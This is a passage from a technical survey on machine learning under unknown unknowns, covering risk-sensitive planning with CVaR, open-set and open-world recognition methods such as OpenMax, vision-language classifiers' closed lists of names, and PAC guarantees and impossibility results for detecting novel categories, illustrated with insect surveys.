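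The proof needs at least one misclassified point for every choice of w and b. A point well on the correct side of the boundary can be moved some distance without adding to the loss, which would waste part of the adversary's budget. The theorem therefore applies only when no flat boundary separates the training classes, a condition that Dietterich's summary leaves out. It doesn't extend to deep networks, which are not linear and often fit their training data perfectly. The adversary can also only move existing training points, for example by slightly blurring a caddisfly, and can't change their labels or add new objects such as twigs.

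*Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (2009) shows that small changes to the data hardly affect a support vector machine if the penalty's strength stays fixed. This protection disappears if the penalty shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, but the known proofs that the classifier approaches the best possible accuracy rely on shrinking it in this way.

The third idea is to plan for bad outcomes with **conditional value at risk** (CVaR). An ordinary planner maximises the average reward, so it may accept a conservation policy with a good average even if the species goes extinct a quarter of the time. CVaR at level α is the average reward over the worst α share of outcomes. In Dietterich's illustration, the worst 10% of outcomes averaged 3.06 under one policy. A policy chosen to maximise CVaR raised this to 3.94 but significantly reduced the potential for high rewards.

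Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that this caution also protects against errors in the model. They considered an agent in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to the next state with some probability. An adversary multiplies the probability of each step by a factor δₜ. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any possible path must not exceed a budget η:

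δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η

The highest average cost that this adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the original cost at α = 1/η. For example, if one of ten equally likely paths ends in a crash, an adversary with η = 10 can multiply the probability of the crash by ten, which makes it certain. The average cost is then the cost of the worst tenth of the paths, which is the CVaR at α = 0.1. In general, the adversary does the most harm by moving all the probability onto the worst 1/η of paths. The limit η applies to the whole path, so with η = 10, an adversary that triples the probability of a bad first step can raise the probability of what follows by at most a factor of 10/3.

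The factors multiply probabilities, so an event with probability zero keeps probability zero. CVaR can protect an agent that underestimates a listed danger, but the theorem does not guarantee protection against an unlisted one.

Chow and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid with 80 obstacles. They computed routes from an accurate map, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half. In 400 runs, the ordinary policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy, with α = 0.11, failed 5 times. The CVaR policy's successful journeys were about 4% less efficient. The test goes slightly beyond the theorem, because a displaced obstacle can cause a collision in a cell where the planner's model treated one as impossible. The CVaR policy probably did better because its routes left more room around the obstacles. That extra room would not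 help with an obstacle in the middle of an area that the map showed as clear.

CVaR is also harder to compute than an average. Planners usually work backwards, finding the best action at each state from the values of the states that follow. According to *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), this method fails for CVaR. It fails because the worst tenth of all journeys need not consist of the worst tenth from each intermediate state. Chow and colleagues solved the problem by adding the current risk level to the description of the state, and their program took about two hours on the grid.

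The fourth idea, **robust inference**, applies similar caution to conclusions. Dietterich gave three examples. Hierarchical Bayesian models treat the probabilities themselves as uncertain. Credal networks replace a single probability distribution with a set of them, so the conclusion can be a range, such as a 2% to 10% chance of a flat battery. These bounds hold if the true distribution belongs to the set, but computing them exactly is usually infeasible. The third example, a diagnostic method by Adnan Darwiche and colleagues, chooses the test most likely to produce a diagnosis that further tests would not change. It is limited to the tests and diagnoses in its model, as MYCIN was.

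### Four ideas for unknown unknowns

For things outside the model, Dietterich's fifth idea was to **detect that the model is failing** before it causes a serious error. One approach is to place an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. Another is change-point detection, which compares the latest k inputs in a stream with the k before them. A common test uses a measure of similarity between two inputs:

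difference = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same source, the result is close to zero. An engineer can choose the false alarm rate by setting the threshold, but the chance of detecting a change depends on k and the size of the change. A large k makes the test more sensitive but delays the alarm. At the rate of new groups in the Finnish survey, a batch of 1,000 specimens would contain about four, probably too few to make the batch look different.

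Dietterich's 2017 talk suggested other warning signs. A text recogniser could compare how often it reports each letter with that letter's usual frequency in English. A speech recogniser could check whether sounds arrive at their normal intervals. A planning agent's estimated value should rise as it approaches its goal, so a fall may mean that something new is in the way. ALVINN, an early self-steering system, reconstructed the camera image from the same internal features it used for steering, and a poor reconstruction meant that the steering was also unreliable.

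In the insect project, monochrome images were enough to tell the known insects apart, but colour was very useful for spotting new ones, so information that isn't needed for classification may still help with detecting novelty.

The sixth idea was to use **causal models**, which represent what happens when someone intervenes, and to carry what they have learned into new settings. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is valid, a property they called transportability. Suppose a treatment works for 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and a trial had equal numbers of each, so it worked for 60% overall. Another city has three older patients for every younger one. If age is the only relevant difference between the two groups, the result for the second city is:

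P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here do(x) means giving the treatment, y is success, z is the age group, and an asterisk marks the second city. The formula predicts a success rate of 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. The formula is proved, but someone must first state where the two cities may differ. If the second city also has an unlisted drug-resistant strain, the prediction may be wrong. Dietterich placed causal models among his answers to unknown unknowns, but this proof deals with differences that someone already suspects.

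The seventh idea, **portfolios**, came from Marvin Minsky, who observed that people usually know several ways of doing something and can switch when one fails. Dietterich's main example was *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011), a program for satisfiability (SAT) problems, which involve determining whether a set of variables can be given true and false values that satisfy every condition in a list. *SATzilla* built on the fact that no single solver is best at all of these problems.

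In the version Dietterich describes, SATzilla first runs one solver for five seconds, which usually solves 40–45% of the problems, and then a second for two seconds, which solves another 5–14%. It then measures 48 features of each remaining problem, such as the number of variables, predicts how long each of its main solvers would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. On a set of 1,490 handmade problems with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, SATzilla solved 92%, while the best single solver solved 80%.

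A perfect selector would have solved 100%, but only because Xu and colleagues had removed every problem that none of their solvers could finish. In a later collection of 5,680 problems, 19 solvers together could solve 71.8%, and the researchers again removed the rest. A portfolio helps when at least one of its solvers can solve the problem. SATzilla's designers must also choose training problems that represent those it will later be used on. In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, Nikolić (2011) replaced SATzilla's elaborate predictions with a comparison to similar past problems and reported a more efficient system, but the new system also relied on a large training set.

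Another advantage of SAT solvers over classifiers is that a program can check a proposed solution against every condition to confirm that the solver has succeeded. If five neural networks all misclassify a twig as a stonefly, no such check reveals the mistake. Horvitz also discussed algorithm portfolios as a source of robustness in a later talk, according to ACM's *AI, People, and the Open World with Eric Horvitz*.

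Dietterich wanted portfolios of knowledge as well as of algorithms. Minsky had described two ways to understand an arch made of toy blocks, structurally as two upright blocks supporting a third, and functionally as something that makes a child change hands when pushing a toy car through it. A system with both kinds of understanding might recognise an unusual arch that fits only one of them. Dietterich contrasted this with a program that captioned a photograph "a black and white cat is sitting on a chair". The program included "sitting" because people often use the word for pictures with cats and chairs. It had no knowledge that the chair's owner would soon want it back.

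The last idea was to expand the model, either by hand, as in Cyc, or by extracting facts from the web. Dietterich said that existing systems fail mainly because "they have a model of almost nothing", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that complex models are undesirable. He acknowledged that every addition may be wrong and that reasoning can spread the error to other conclusions. Search engines can manage this because millions of daily queries expose mistakes, but a surgical robot has far fewer chances to learn from its errors, and each one can do more harm.

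The ideas with proofs are robust optimisation, regularisation of the linear support vector machine, CVaR, the bounds in credal networks, and the transport of causal results. Each proof specifies a set of possible errors or differences and shows what holds for all of them. Nobody can specify such a set for things they have not thought of. Dietterich offered experiments and examples, but no guarantees, for portfolios, model expansion and the detection of individual novel inputs.

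### The 2024 progress report

In 2024, Dietterich recalled robust optimisation, risk-sensitive objectives and anomaly detection as the methods of his earlier address. He discussed only anomaly detection at length, and left out portfolios and robust inference. Causality remained a goal because he wanted a way to prove that a model had not learned spurious correlations. Foundation models had made expanding the model much more practical, and he credited them with "revolutionary improvements in learned representations".

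He added a second kind of novelty, the unknown hazard. Engineers usually list the known hazards, leave a safety margin around each, and optimise the design within those limits. The result is robust to those hazards but fragile when conditions change in a way nobody considered. To catch such cases early, he proposed looking for near misses, including those where a person prevented an accident by getting out of the way. Drawing on studies of high-reliability organisations, he also suggested keeping the whole design process "on standby" so that engineers could revise a system quickly.

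Some repairs are straightforward, such as collecting examples of a new category and retraining the classifier. A new hazard may require adding variables to the system, or sensors to measure them. For the longer term, Dietterich called for machine learning with guarantees that don't depend on new data coming from the same distribution as the training data. One possibility was to verify that a learned function is smooth, so that its output cannot jump between training points.

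## Classifiers that can reject new classes

Anomaly detection, which Dietterich discussed at greatest length in 2024, can give a classifier the option of answering "none of these". Computer vision researchers call the whole task open-set recognition. The system has to classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from new ones. Rejecting low-confidence answers worked poorly on the stream insects. One difficulty with this approach is that a classifier can be most confident about inputs far from all its training data.

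### Why confidence can rise with distance

Suppose a two-class classifier gives a photograph logits of 2 and 1. Softmax then assigns the first class a probability of 0.73. Each logit is a weighted sum of the photograph's feature values. If another photograph has feature values ten times as large, its logits are 20 and 10, and the probability rises to 0.99995, even if no training image has similar feature values. Training finds a boundary that separates the known classes but does not limit how far the region on each side extends.

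Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal account of the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They imagine a classifier trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds. It labels a raccoon "dog" if the raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the boundary, even if it lies far from all the training images. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This wide margin makes the classifier less likely to confuse the known animals, but it doesn't limit how far the "dog" region extends beyond the training images of dogs.

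An engineer could add a class called "other" and fill it with images of leaves and twigs. The classifier would then divide all possible images into 55 regions instead of 54, and an image of a snail shell could still fall into any of them.

Rejecting uncertain answers is an older idea, meant for inputs that could belong to either of two known classes. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that a classifier with this reject option still works under the closed-world assumption. As Boult and colleagues put it in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), "uncertain is not unknown", and a novel input need not look like a borderline case.

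### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all the training examples open space. To define it, take a ball Sₒ in the space of feature values, large enough to contain all the training data and a lot of empty space. Remove a small ball around each training example, and what remains is the open space O. Let f(x) be 1 wherever the classifier's answer is "dog" and 0 everywhere else. The open space risk is then:

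R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_Sₒ f(x) dx

Open space risk is the share of the "dog" region that lies in open space. In a simplified version, all the training data lie inside a ball of radius 1 at the centre of a larger ball of radius 10, and the space between them counts as open space. If a flat boundary passes through the centre, the classifier labels half of each ball "dog". With d features, the volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the risk is 1 − (1/10)^d. That is 0.99 for two features, 0.999 for three, and practically 1 for the hundreds of features in a neural network.

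Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as finding the function f that minimises:

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f), for f in H

R_E is the error on the training data, λ sets how much that error counts, and H is the family of functions that the designer allows. The choice of H matters a great deal because the formula alone does not exclude useless solutions. For example, a classifier that accepted only images inside a tiny ball around each training photograph of a dog would have no open space risk and no training error, but it would reject almost every new photograph of a dog.

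"Toward Open Set Recognition" avoids this problem in its own method, the 1-vs-set machine, by allowing only flat boundaries. The method adds a second boundary parallel to the first and accepts inputs between the two. As the large ball grows, this slab's share of the ball shrinks toward zero. But the slab extends forever in the directions parallel to its boundaries, so it can contain points very far from any dog.

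The theory also treats every part of open space alike, because nobody has a reason to expect one label there rather than another. Real new classes are less evenly spread. An unlisted mayfly is likely to lie close to the listed mayflies, so shrinking the "mayfly" region far from them does not help to catch it. A classifier with a low open space risk may therefore still have a low detection rate.

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a recognition problem is:

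openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those that the system has to identify. Geng and colleagues noticed that the formula can give a negative openness. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, openness is about −5%. They replaced the target classes in the formula with the training classes, which gives 11% for the same case. With the corrected formula, openness is 71% for a system trained on 54 classes and tested on 1,200, including the original 54. The measure only counts classes, so adding ten unlisted kinds of mayfly to a test raises openness as much as adding ten kinds of kitchen utensil, although the utensils are much easier to reject.

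### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) applied these ideas to neural networks with OpenMax, which replaces softmax in a trained network. OpenMax uses the whole list of logits, which they call the activation vector. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually gets high logits for whales and other sharks too, and low ones for birds and baseballs. An image with a high logit for "hammerhead" but an unusual pattern across the other classes may show something else.

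OpenMax works as follows:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to the mean and keep the 20 largest distances. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to them. This gives a function F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ come from the fit. F is near 0 for ordinary distances and approaches 1 for distances beyond those seen in training.
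3. For a new image, rank the classes by logit and reduce the ten highest. The logit vᵢ at rank i is multiplied by ωᵢ = 1 − ((10 − i)/10) × Fᵢ(dᵢ), where dᵢ is the image's distance from that class's mean.
4. Add up everything removed in this way, Σ vᵢ(1 − ωᵢ), and use the total as the logit of a new class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

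The printed algorithm has 1 − F where step 3 has F. That must be a mistake, because 1 − F would penalise typical images instead of unusual ones.

If three classes have logits of 5, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.976. When the image is far from all three means, every F is 1 and the logits shrink to 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The "unknown" class gets a logit of 4.5 + 0.8 = 5.3, the total removed from the other logits. Its probability is then 0.98, so OpenMax rejects the image. When the image is close to the first mean and far from the others, the first logit stays at 5, "unknown" gets only 0.8, and the first class has a probability of 0.97.

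Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a network that recognises 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection with about 57% accuracy. Their 80,000 test images included 50,000 from the known classes and 15,000 from 360 other classes. The remaining 15,000 were "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which a network confidently assigns to a class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network.

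OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting fooling images. It was weak on novel classes that closely resemble known ones, such as another species of shark, because their activation vectors are also similar. Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open space risk when distance is measured between activation vectors. The proof does not cover errors in which the network maps a new object near a known class's mean, which can happen. Bendale and Boult also needed sample images from outside the known classes to choose the method's settings.

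### A detector in front of the classifier

OpenMax relies on features that the network learned in order to tell the known classes apart. Dietterich's design puts a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier, so the detector can use information that the classifier ignores, such as colour in the insect photographs.

In his letter-recognition test, the detector was an isolation forest, which splits the training data at random values of random features until each example is alone. Unusual examples need fewer splits, so they get higher anomaly scores. The detector did better than a rule based on the classifier's confidence, but it still had to reject half of the known letters to miss fewer than 5% of the novel ones. At those rates, a sample of 900 known insects and 100 novel ones would produce 450 false alarms and at least 95 true ones, so an entomologist would have to check more than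 half of the sample by hand.

Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, used one neural network to detect unknowns and another to classify the known classes. They argue that a single network doing both tasks is not specialised for either. Their detector learned to place known images in one region of its feature space and sample unknowns in another, and it rejected new images whose features were close to the average of the sample unknowns.

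On Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, Brignac and Mahalanobis's system had an AUROC of 0.724, against 0.629 for a detector that used the classifier's largest logit. But an earlier method that trained a single network with examples of unknown classes reached 0.722, so most of the gain probably came from the examples and not from the separate detector. For each dataset, Brignac and Mahalanobis trained their detector on half of the unknown classes. In one test, with six animals as the known classes and four vehicles as the unknown ones, the AUROC was 0.975, but training on two kinds of vehicle would have helped the detector a great deal with the other two.

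Sample unknowns can still be useful when designers have a good idea of what will turn up. Tan and colleagues trained their insect classifier with extra species that it did not have to name. Each extra species usually resembled only a few of the known ones, so it showed where those classes should end. On the Central American part of Open-Insect, the method detected unknown species better than earlier methods and still recognised the known ones well. Designers can also measure something other than appearance. *TerraIncognita* describes a model that combined photographs with DNA barcodes (short stretches of DNA that differ between species) and detected unseen species well.

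### The open-world cycle

A classifier that rejects unfamiliar insects leaves an entomologist with a pile of unnamed specimens. If 30 of them belong to one species that isn't among its classes, the system should learn to recognise that species. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) called the combined task of rejecting unfamiliar inputs and learning new classes from them open-world recognition. The system detects novel inputs, people group and label them, and the system adds the new classes and continues classifying.

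Adding a class is difficult for an ordinary neural network. If it trains only on images of the new class, it tends to lose the old ones, because all the classes depend on the same weights. Retraining on everything avoids this but took days for a 1,000-class network in 2015. The method in *Towards Open World Recognition*, called Nearest Non-Outlier, represents each class by the average μᵢ of its training images. Its score for class i is proportional to:

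1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμᵢ‖ / τ

W is a learned transformation that brings images of the same class closer together. An image's score for a class is positive only if the image is within a maximum distance, τ, of the class's average. An image at distances of 0.8τ and 1.3τ from two class averages is assigned to the first class, while one at 1.1τ and 1.3τ is labeled unknown. The researchers chose τ by treating some of the training classes as if they were novel.

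To learn a new class, the system only has to average its labelled images, which takes almost no time and doesn't change the other averages. Some images that used to be closest to an old class can still end up closest to the new one, and accuracy on the known classes fell gradually as their number grew. The transformation W also stays fixed, although it may not suit later classes. Results were better when the system learned W from 200 classes than from 50.

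In the largest test, the system started with 200 ImageNet classes, grew to 500, and was then tested on images from those 500 and another 500. It did almost 74% better than the same kind of classifier without a distance limit, which could not reject anything and so got every novel image wrong. But the experiment did not run the full cycle, because Bendale and Boult supplied perfect labels for each new class regardless of what the system had detected. They noted that errors would compound if a system learned from its own results.

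### Category discovery

Labelling by people is the slowest part of the cycle. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) proposed seven simple systems that find and learn new classes in a stream of images without human labels. In generalised category discovery, a related line of research, a system receives labelled images of known classes and a mixed collection of unlabelled images, and has to sort the collection into the known classes and new groups. An entomologist could then name a whole group at once.

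The photographs alone don't determine which grouping is right, because the same mayflies could be grouped by species, age or camera angle. The labelled classes suggest which grouping to use. If the known groups are species, the new ones should be too. A typical system therefore trains one network on both the labelled and the unlabelled images, so that the features that separate known species also help to separate new ones.

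The drawback of this sharing is that the features that work best for known classes may not suit new ones. *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement* (2026) tries to address this conflict by coordinating the training signals, while *When Recognition Meets Discovery* (2026) argues that recognition and discovery need not share one feature space.

Scoring is also awkward because discovered groups have no names. Researchers usually pair the groups with the true classes in whatever way gives the highest accuracy. If a system has swapped two known species, this pairing can swap them back and count every image as correct, but in use the system would report one species' count under the other's name. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) addresses wrong pairings.

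The version closest to the open-world cycle adds new classes in several stages. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) tested a method over five stages and measured how well it found new classes and how much it forgot old ones. Overall accuracy improved by 1.26% to 1.74% on three standard datasets.

The classes in those datasets have hundreds of images each, but the new groups in the Finnish survey had an average of three specimens each. With a detector like the Oregon State system's, a discovery method would have to find two or three similar insects among thousands of false alarms. An expert who looks at individual specimens is hard to replace when new groups are this rare.

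### Vision-language models and lists of names

Vision-language models seem to avoid these problems, because a user can add a class by typing its name, with no new training. Researchers call such models open-vocabulary. A model such as CLIP learns from images and captions collected from the web. It turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, so that an image and a phrase that match get similar lists. To classify a photograph, a user supplies some names and the model picks the name whose list is most similar to the photograph's.

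Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that the user's list of class names recreates the closed set. They ran 50,000 ImageNet images through six vision-language classifiers twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second run was wrong and should have received low confidence. They pooled these wrong answers with the correct ones from the first run and set a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct ones. Only 46% to 58% of the answers above the threshold were correct. For CLIP, the figure was 46%, compared with 38% if every answer in the pool were accepted. With a threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct, no classifier kept more than 12% of its correct answers.

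Two simple remedies had drawbacks. One was to add made-up words such as "braxl" to the list and reject any image whose best match was one of them. With 2,500 such words, the ImageBind model made 22,872 errors on the images whose names were missing from the list, down from 50,000, but its accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Adding real nouns instead made the models worse at both naming known objects and rejecting unknown ones, so listing every noun in the dictionary is unlikely to work.

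Miller and colleagues also tested seven open-vocabulary object detectors, which find and name several objects in each picture. With the threshold set to keep 95% of correct detections, at most about one in five accepted detections was correct. Most of the detectors already had a "background" option for objects that were not on the list.

The argument applies to any system that has to choose from a list. A model that writes a free description could correctly identify a twig, although a survey with columns for 54 insects would still need a rule for that answer. The model must also know what a twig looks like. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of knowledge in *What Remains OOD?*, using 30,752 images of 560 unusual concepts, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. They gave 37 vision-language models the correct phrase for each image and checked whether the similarity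 between image and phrase exceeded a threshold. For each model, they set the threshold so that about 95% of ordinary images would not match any of the phrases.

The best model recognised 79.8% of the images, and 59.6% of a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better. On the full set, models released in 2022 averaged 73.6% and those from 2025 averaged 72.5%, but on the harder subset the average rose from 48.4% to 52.4%. These scores may understate the models' ability to recognise the concepts. Luo and colleagues chose the harder images because one version of CLIP scored them as a poor match for their phrases, and some images from the web may not show the concept. An image can also match the correct phrase better than any other phrase and still score below the threshold.

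## Guaranteeing a detection rate for classes never seen

Miller and colleagues chose confidence thresholds that kept 95% of each model's correct answers. Such a threshold controls how often a system rejects inputs from known classes, but it doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar inputs the system accepts. A stream survey must limit that share too, or unlisted insects will distort its counts.

Controlling false alarms is easy because examples of the known classes are plentiful. An engineer can set aside 1,000 labelled insects, compute their anomaly scores and put the threshold at the 950th lowest. About 5% of future known insects will then raise an alarm. To limit missed alarms to 5% in the same way, the engineer would put the threshold at the 50th lowest score from 1,000 novel insects, but there are no labelled examples of classes that nobody has listed.

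### Recovering the scores of novel items

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, estimated the missing scores from two samples. The clean sample contains only known classes. The mixture sample is unlabelled, and a fraction α of its items belong to novel classes. For any score x, let F₀(x), F_a(x) and F_m(x) be the shares of known items, novel items and the whole mixture that score x or less. Then:

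F_m(x) = (1 − α) F₀(x) + α F_a(x)

The two samples give estimates of F_m and F₀, so if α is known, the only unknown is F_a:

F_a(x) = [F_m(x) − (1 − α) F₀(x)] / α

Suppose the mixture has 1,000 specimens, of which 10% are novel. In the clean sample, 80% of specimens score 0.6 or less, so about 720 of the mixture's 900 known specimens should too. If 725 specimens in the mixture score 0.6 or less, about 5 of them should be novel. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore miss about 5 of the 100 novel specimens and catch about 95%, even though no one has identified any of them. It would also flag about 180 known specimens.

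The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Train an anomaly detector on the clean data and score every item in both samples.
2. For each observed score, compute the share of each sample at or below it.
3. Use the second equation to estimate F_a at each of these scores.
4. Set the threshold at the highest score where the estimate of F_a is at most q, the share of novel items that the designer is willing to miss.

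The highest such score gives the fewest false alarms. The estimate of F_a is the difference of two noisy curves, so it can decrease as x increases or fall below zero. Liu and colleagues tried forcing the estimate to be non-decreasing and non-negative, but this did not improve the results.

### The theorem and its price

Their theorem specifies how much data the algorithm needs. If each sample contains n items, and

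n > ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × [(2 − α)/α]²

then with probability at least 1 − δ the threshold catches at least a share 1 − q − ε of novel items. This is a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and ε is an allowance for sampling error.

The proof uses an inequality by Massart, which limits how far a sample's curve can stray from the true one at any score:

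P(maxₓ |F̂(x) − F(x)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

F̂ is the curve computed from the sample. Computing F_a multiplies any error in F_m by 1/α and any error in F₀ by (1 − α)/α, so if both errors are at most t = αε/(2 − α), the error in F_a is at most ε. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality equal to 1 − √(1 − δ) and solving for n gives the formula. Each curve's error is then at most t with probability at least √(1 − δ). Because the samples are independent, both errors are at most t with probability at least 1 − δ. The inequality covers all scores at once, so the algorithm can use the data to choose its threshold.

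Because of this magnification, rarer novelties require larger samples. If 735 specimens in the example had scored 0.6 or less instead of 725, the estimated share of missed novel items would have risen from 5% to 15%. With ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 315,000 items in each sample when α is 0.1, and about 35 million when α is 0.01. If q is also 0.05, samples of these sizes guarantee a detection rate of 90% with 95% confidence. If α matched the proportion of new groups in the Finnish invertebrate survey, 72 in 18,279, each sample would need more than 220 million specimens, over 5,000 times as many as the survey photographed.

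Far fewer specimens would be needed if they were labelled. By Massart's inequality, 738 labelled novel specimens would be enough to estimate F_a directly with the same accuracy and confidence. When α is 0.1, an expert could find that many by identifying about 7,400 specimens from the mixture, without knowing α beforehand. Judged by these bounds, the unlabelled method is worthwhile only when data are almost free and labels are very expensive.

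In practice, the method needs less data than the theorem requires. The extended version of the paper, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), tested it on eight standard datasets by treating some classes as known and the rest as novel. With q = 5%, detection rates were very close to 95% on the four largest datasets, which had 5,263 to 10,000 items per sample. For 10,000 items and α = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only about 67%. Detection rates missed the target more often when the samples were small and contained few novel items.

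The false alarm rates varied much more, from 0.06% to 85.05% on the six datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, depending on the dataset and on α. The theorem holds however bad the anomaly detector is, because a detector that cannot separate novel items from known ones can still catch 95% of the novel ones by flagging almost everything. The guarantee would be of little use to an entomologist who had to check 85% of the known insects by hand.

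### Where α comes from

The algorithm also needs α. An upper bound α′ is enough, as long as the mixture's scores don't run lower than those of the known items, meaning that F₀(x) ≥ F_m(x) for every x. If the engineer in the example assumes that 12% of specimens are novel, the mixture should contain 880 known specimens, of which about 704 score 0.6 or less. The algorithm counts the other 21 of the 725 low-scoring specimens as novel, which is 17.5% of the assumed 120. It therefore lowers the threshold, which catches more novel specimens but also flags more known ones.

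Even a small overestimate of α can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated α by between 0.002 and 0.01 on the UCI datasets, the detection rate rose by at most 4.7 percentage points, but the false alarm rate rose by as much as 24.6 points. Underestimating α is more dangerous. If the engineer assumes α is 8%, about 736 known specimens should score 0.6 or less, which is more than the 725 observed. The estimate of missed novel specimens is then negative, so the algorithm raises the threshold and misses more novel specimens than it should.

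Unfortunately, the data cannot determine α without further assumptions. For any α′ larger than α, the same mixture can be written as:

F_m = (1 − α′) F₀ + α′ F_a′, where F_a′ = [(α′ − α) F₀ + α F_a] / α′

For example, a mixture with 10% novel specimens gives the same scores as one with 20% if half of the novel specimens in the second have the same score distribution as known insects. The data can determine only α₀, the smallest novel share consistent with the two curves. This equals α only if no part of the novel population has the same score distribution as the known population. An unlisted mayfly that looks like a listed one makes α₀ smaller than α. A threshold based on α₀ then accounts only for the novel insects that stand out, and it can miss most of the look-alikes.

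Liu and colleagues compared nine methods of estimating α₀. On simulated data where known and novel items were well separated, the estimates from all but one method moved towards the true value as the samples grew. That method also consistently overestimated α on the UCI datasets, which caused many false alarms. The new estimator they proposed was among the best, but it seriously underestimated α on one dataset where the anomaly detector worked badly.

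None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Blanchard and colleagues that, under a mild condition on the known data, no method can give a useful upper bound on α₀ that holds for every distribution. The bound therefore has to come from an expert's knowledge or from labelling part of the mixture.

### Future novelties must resemble past ones

The theorem also requires future novel items to come from the same distribution as those in the mixture sample, although they may become more or less frequent overall. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate for insect surveys but not for inputs chosen by an adversary, who can look for objects with low anomaly scores. The assumption also fails when something appears for the first time, as COVID-19 did.

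The known items must also have the same distribution in both samples, because the algorithm attributes every difference between the two curves to novel items. If the Finnish survey's 2021 specimens had been the clean sample and its 2022 specimens the mixture, the algorithm would have treated part of the change in the known groups' frequencies as novelty.

### What no detector can do

A guarantee that needed no sample of novel items would be better, but it would still have to assume something about them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. For any anomaly score, even one computed from the exact distribution of the known data, there are novel distributions that it detects no better than chance, meaning that the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold. This holds whenever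 different inputs can share a score.

For example, suppose the known data are rolls of a fair die and the score depends on how probable each roll is. Each face has probability 1/6, so every roll gets the same score. A loaded die that always shows six also gets that score every time, so no threshold on the score can separate the two dice. The general proof extends this to any score by keeping the distribution of scores fixed and changing which inputs occur at each score.

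This result is less discouraging than it sounds. It applies to judging one input at a time, and a batch of 20 sixes would show that the die is loaded. The loaded die also produces only faces a fair die can produce, whereas a new species usually looks at least slightly different from every known one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers must specify which novelties they want to detect.

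One natural specification is that novel and known items never look exactly alike. Fang, Li and colleagues examined this case in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable for a family of distributions if a single algorithm, trained only on known data, approaches the best achievable error as the data grow, for every combination of known and novel distributions in the family. Detection is not learnable if the family includes all distributions.

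Even when overlap is ruled out, detection is learnable for standard neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are too many possible images for that to help. Any finite set of training photographs leaves gaps. An image in one of these gaps could show an unusual mayfly or a new species, and the training data are consistent with both. Fang and colleagues concluded that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm", where OOD means out-of-distribution.

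Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition of learnability in which the amount of data required may depend on the distribution. Detection does become learnable if every novel item lies more than some distance τ from every possible known item. The detector accepts an input if it is within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. It never misses a novel item, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the training examples fill in the known region.

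This guarantee needs neither α nor a sample of novel items, but it requires a value for τ that can't be confirmed from known data alone. The detector may accept an unlisted mayfly that is closer than τ to a listed one. Images also have so many features that covering the known region with small balls could take an impossible number of photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri found other sufficient assumptions, for example that the supports don't overlap and either the known or the novel data have a smooth density.

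### Conformal tests

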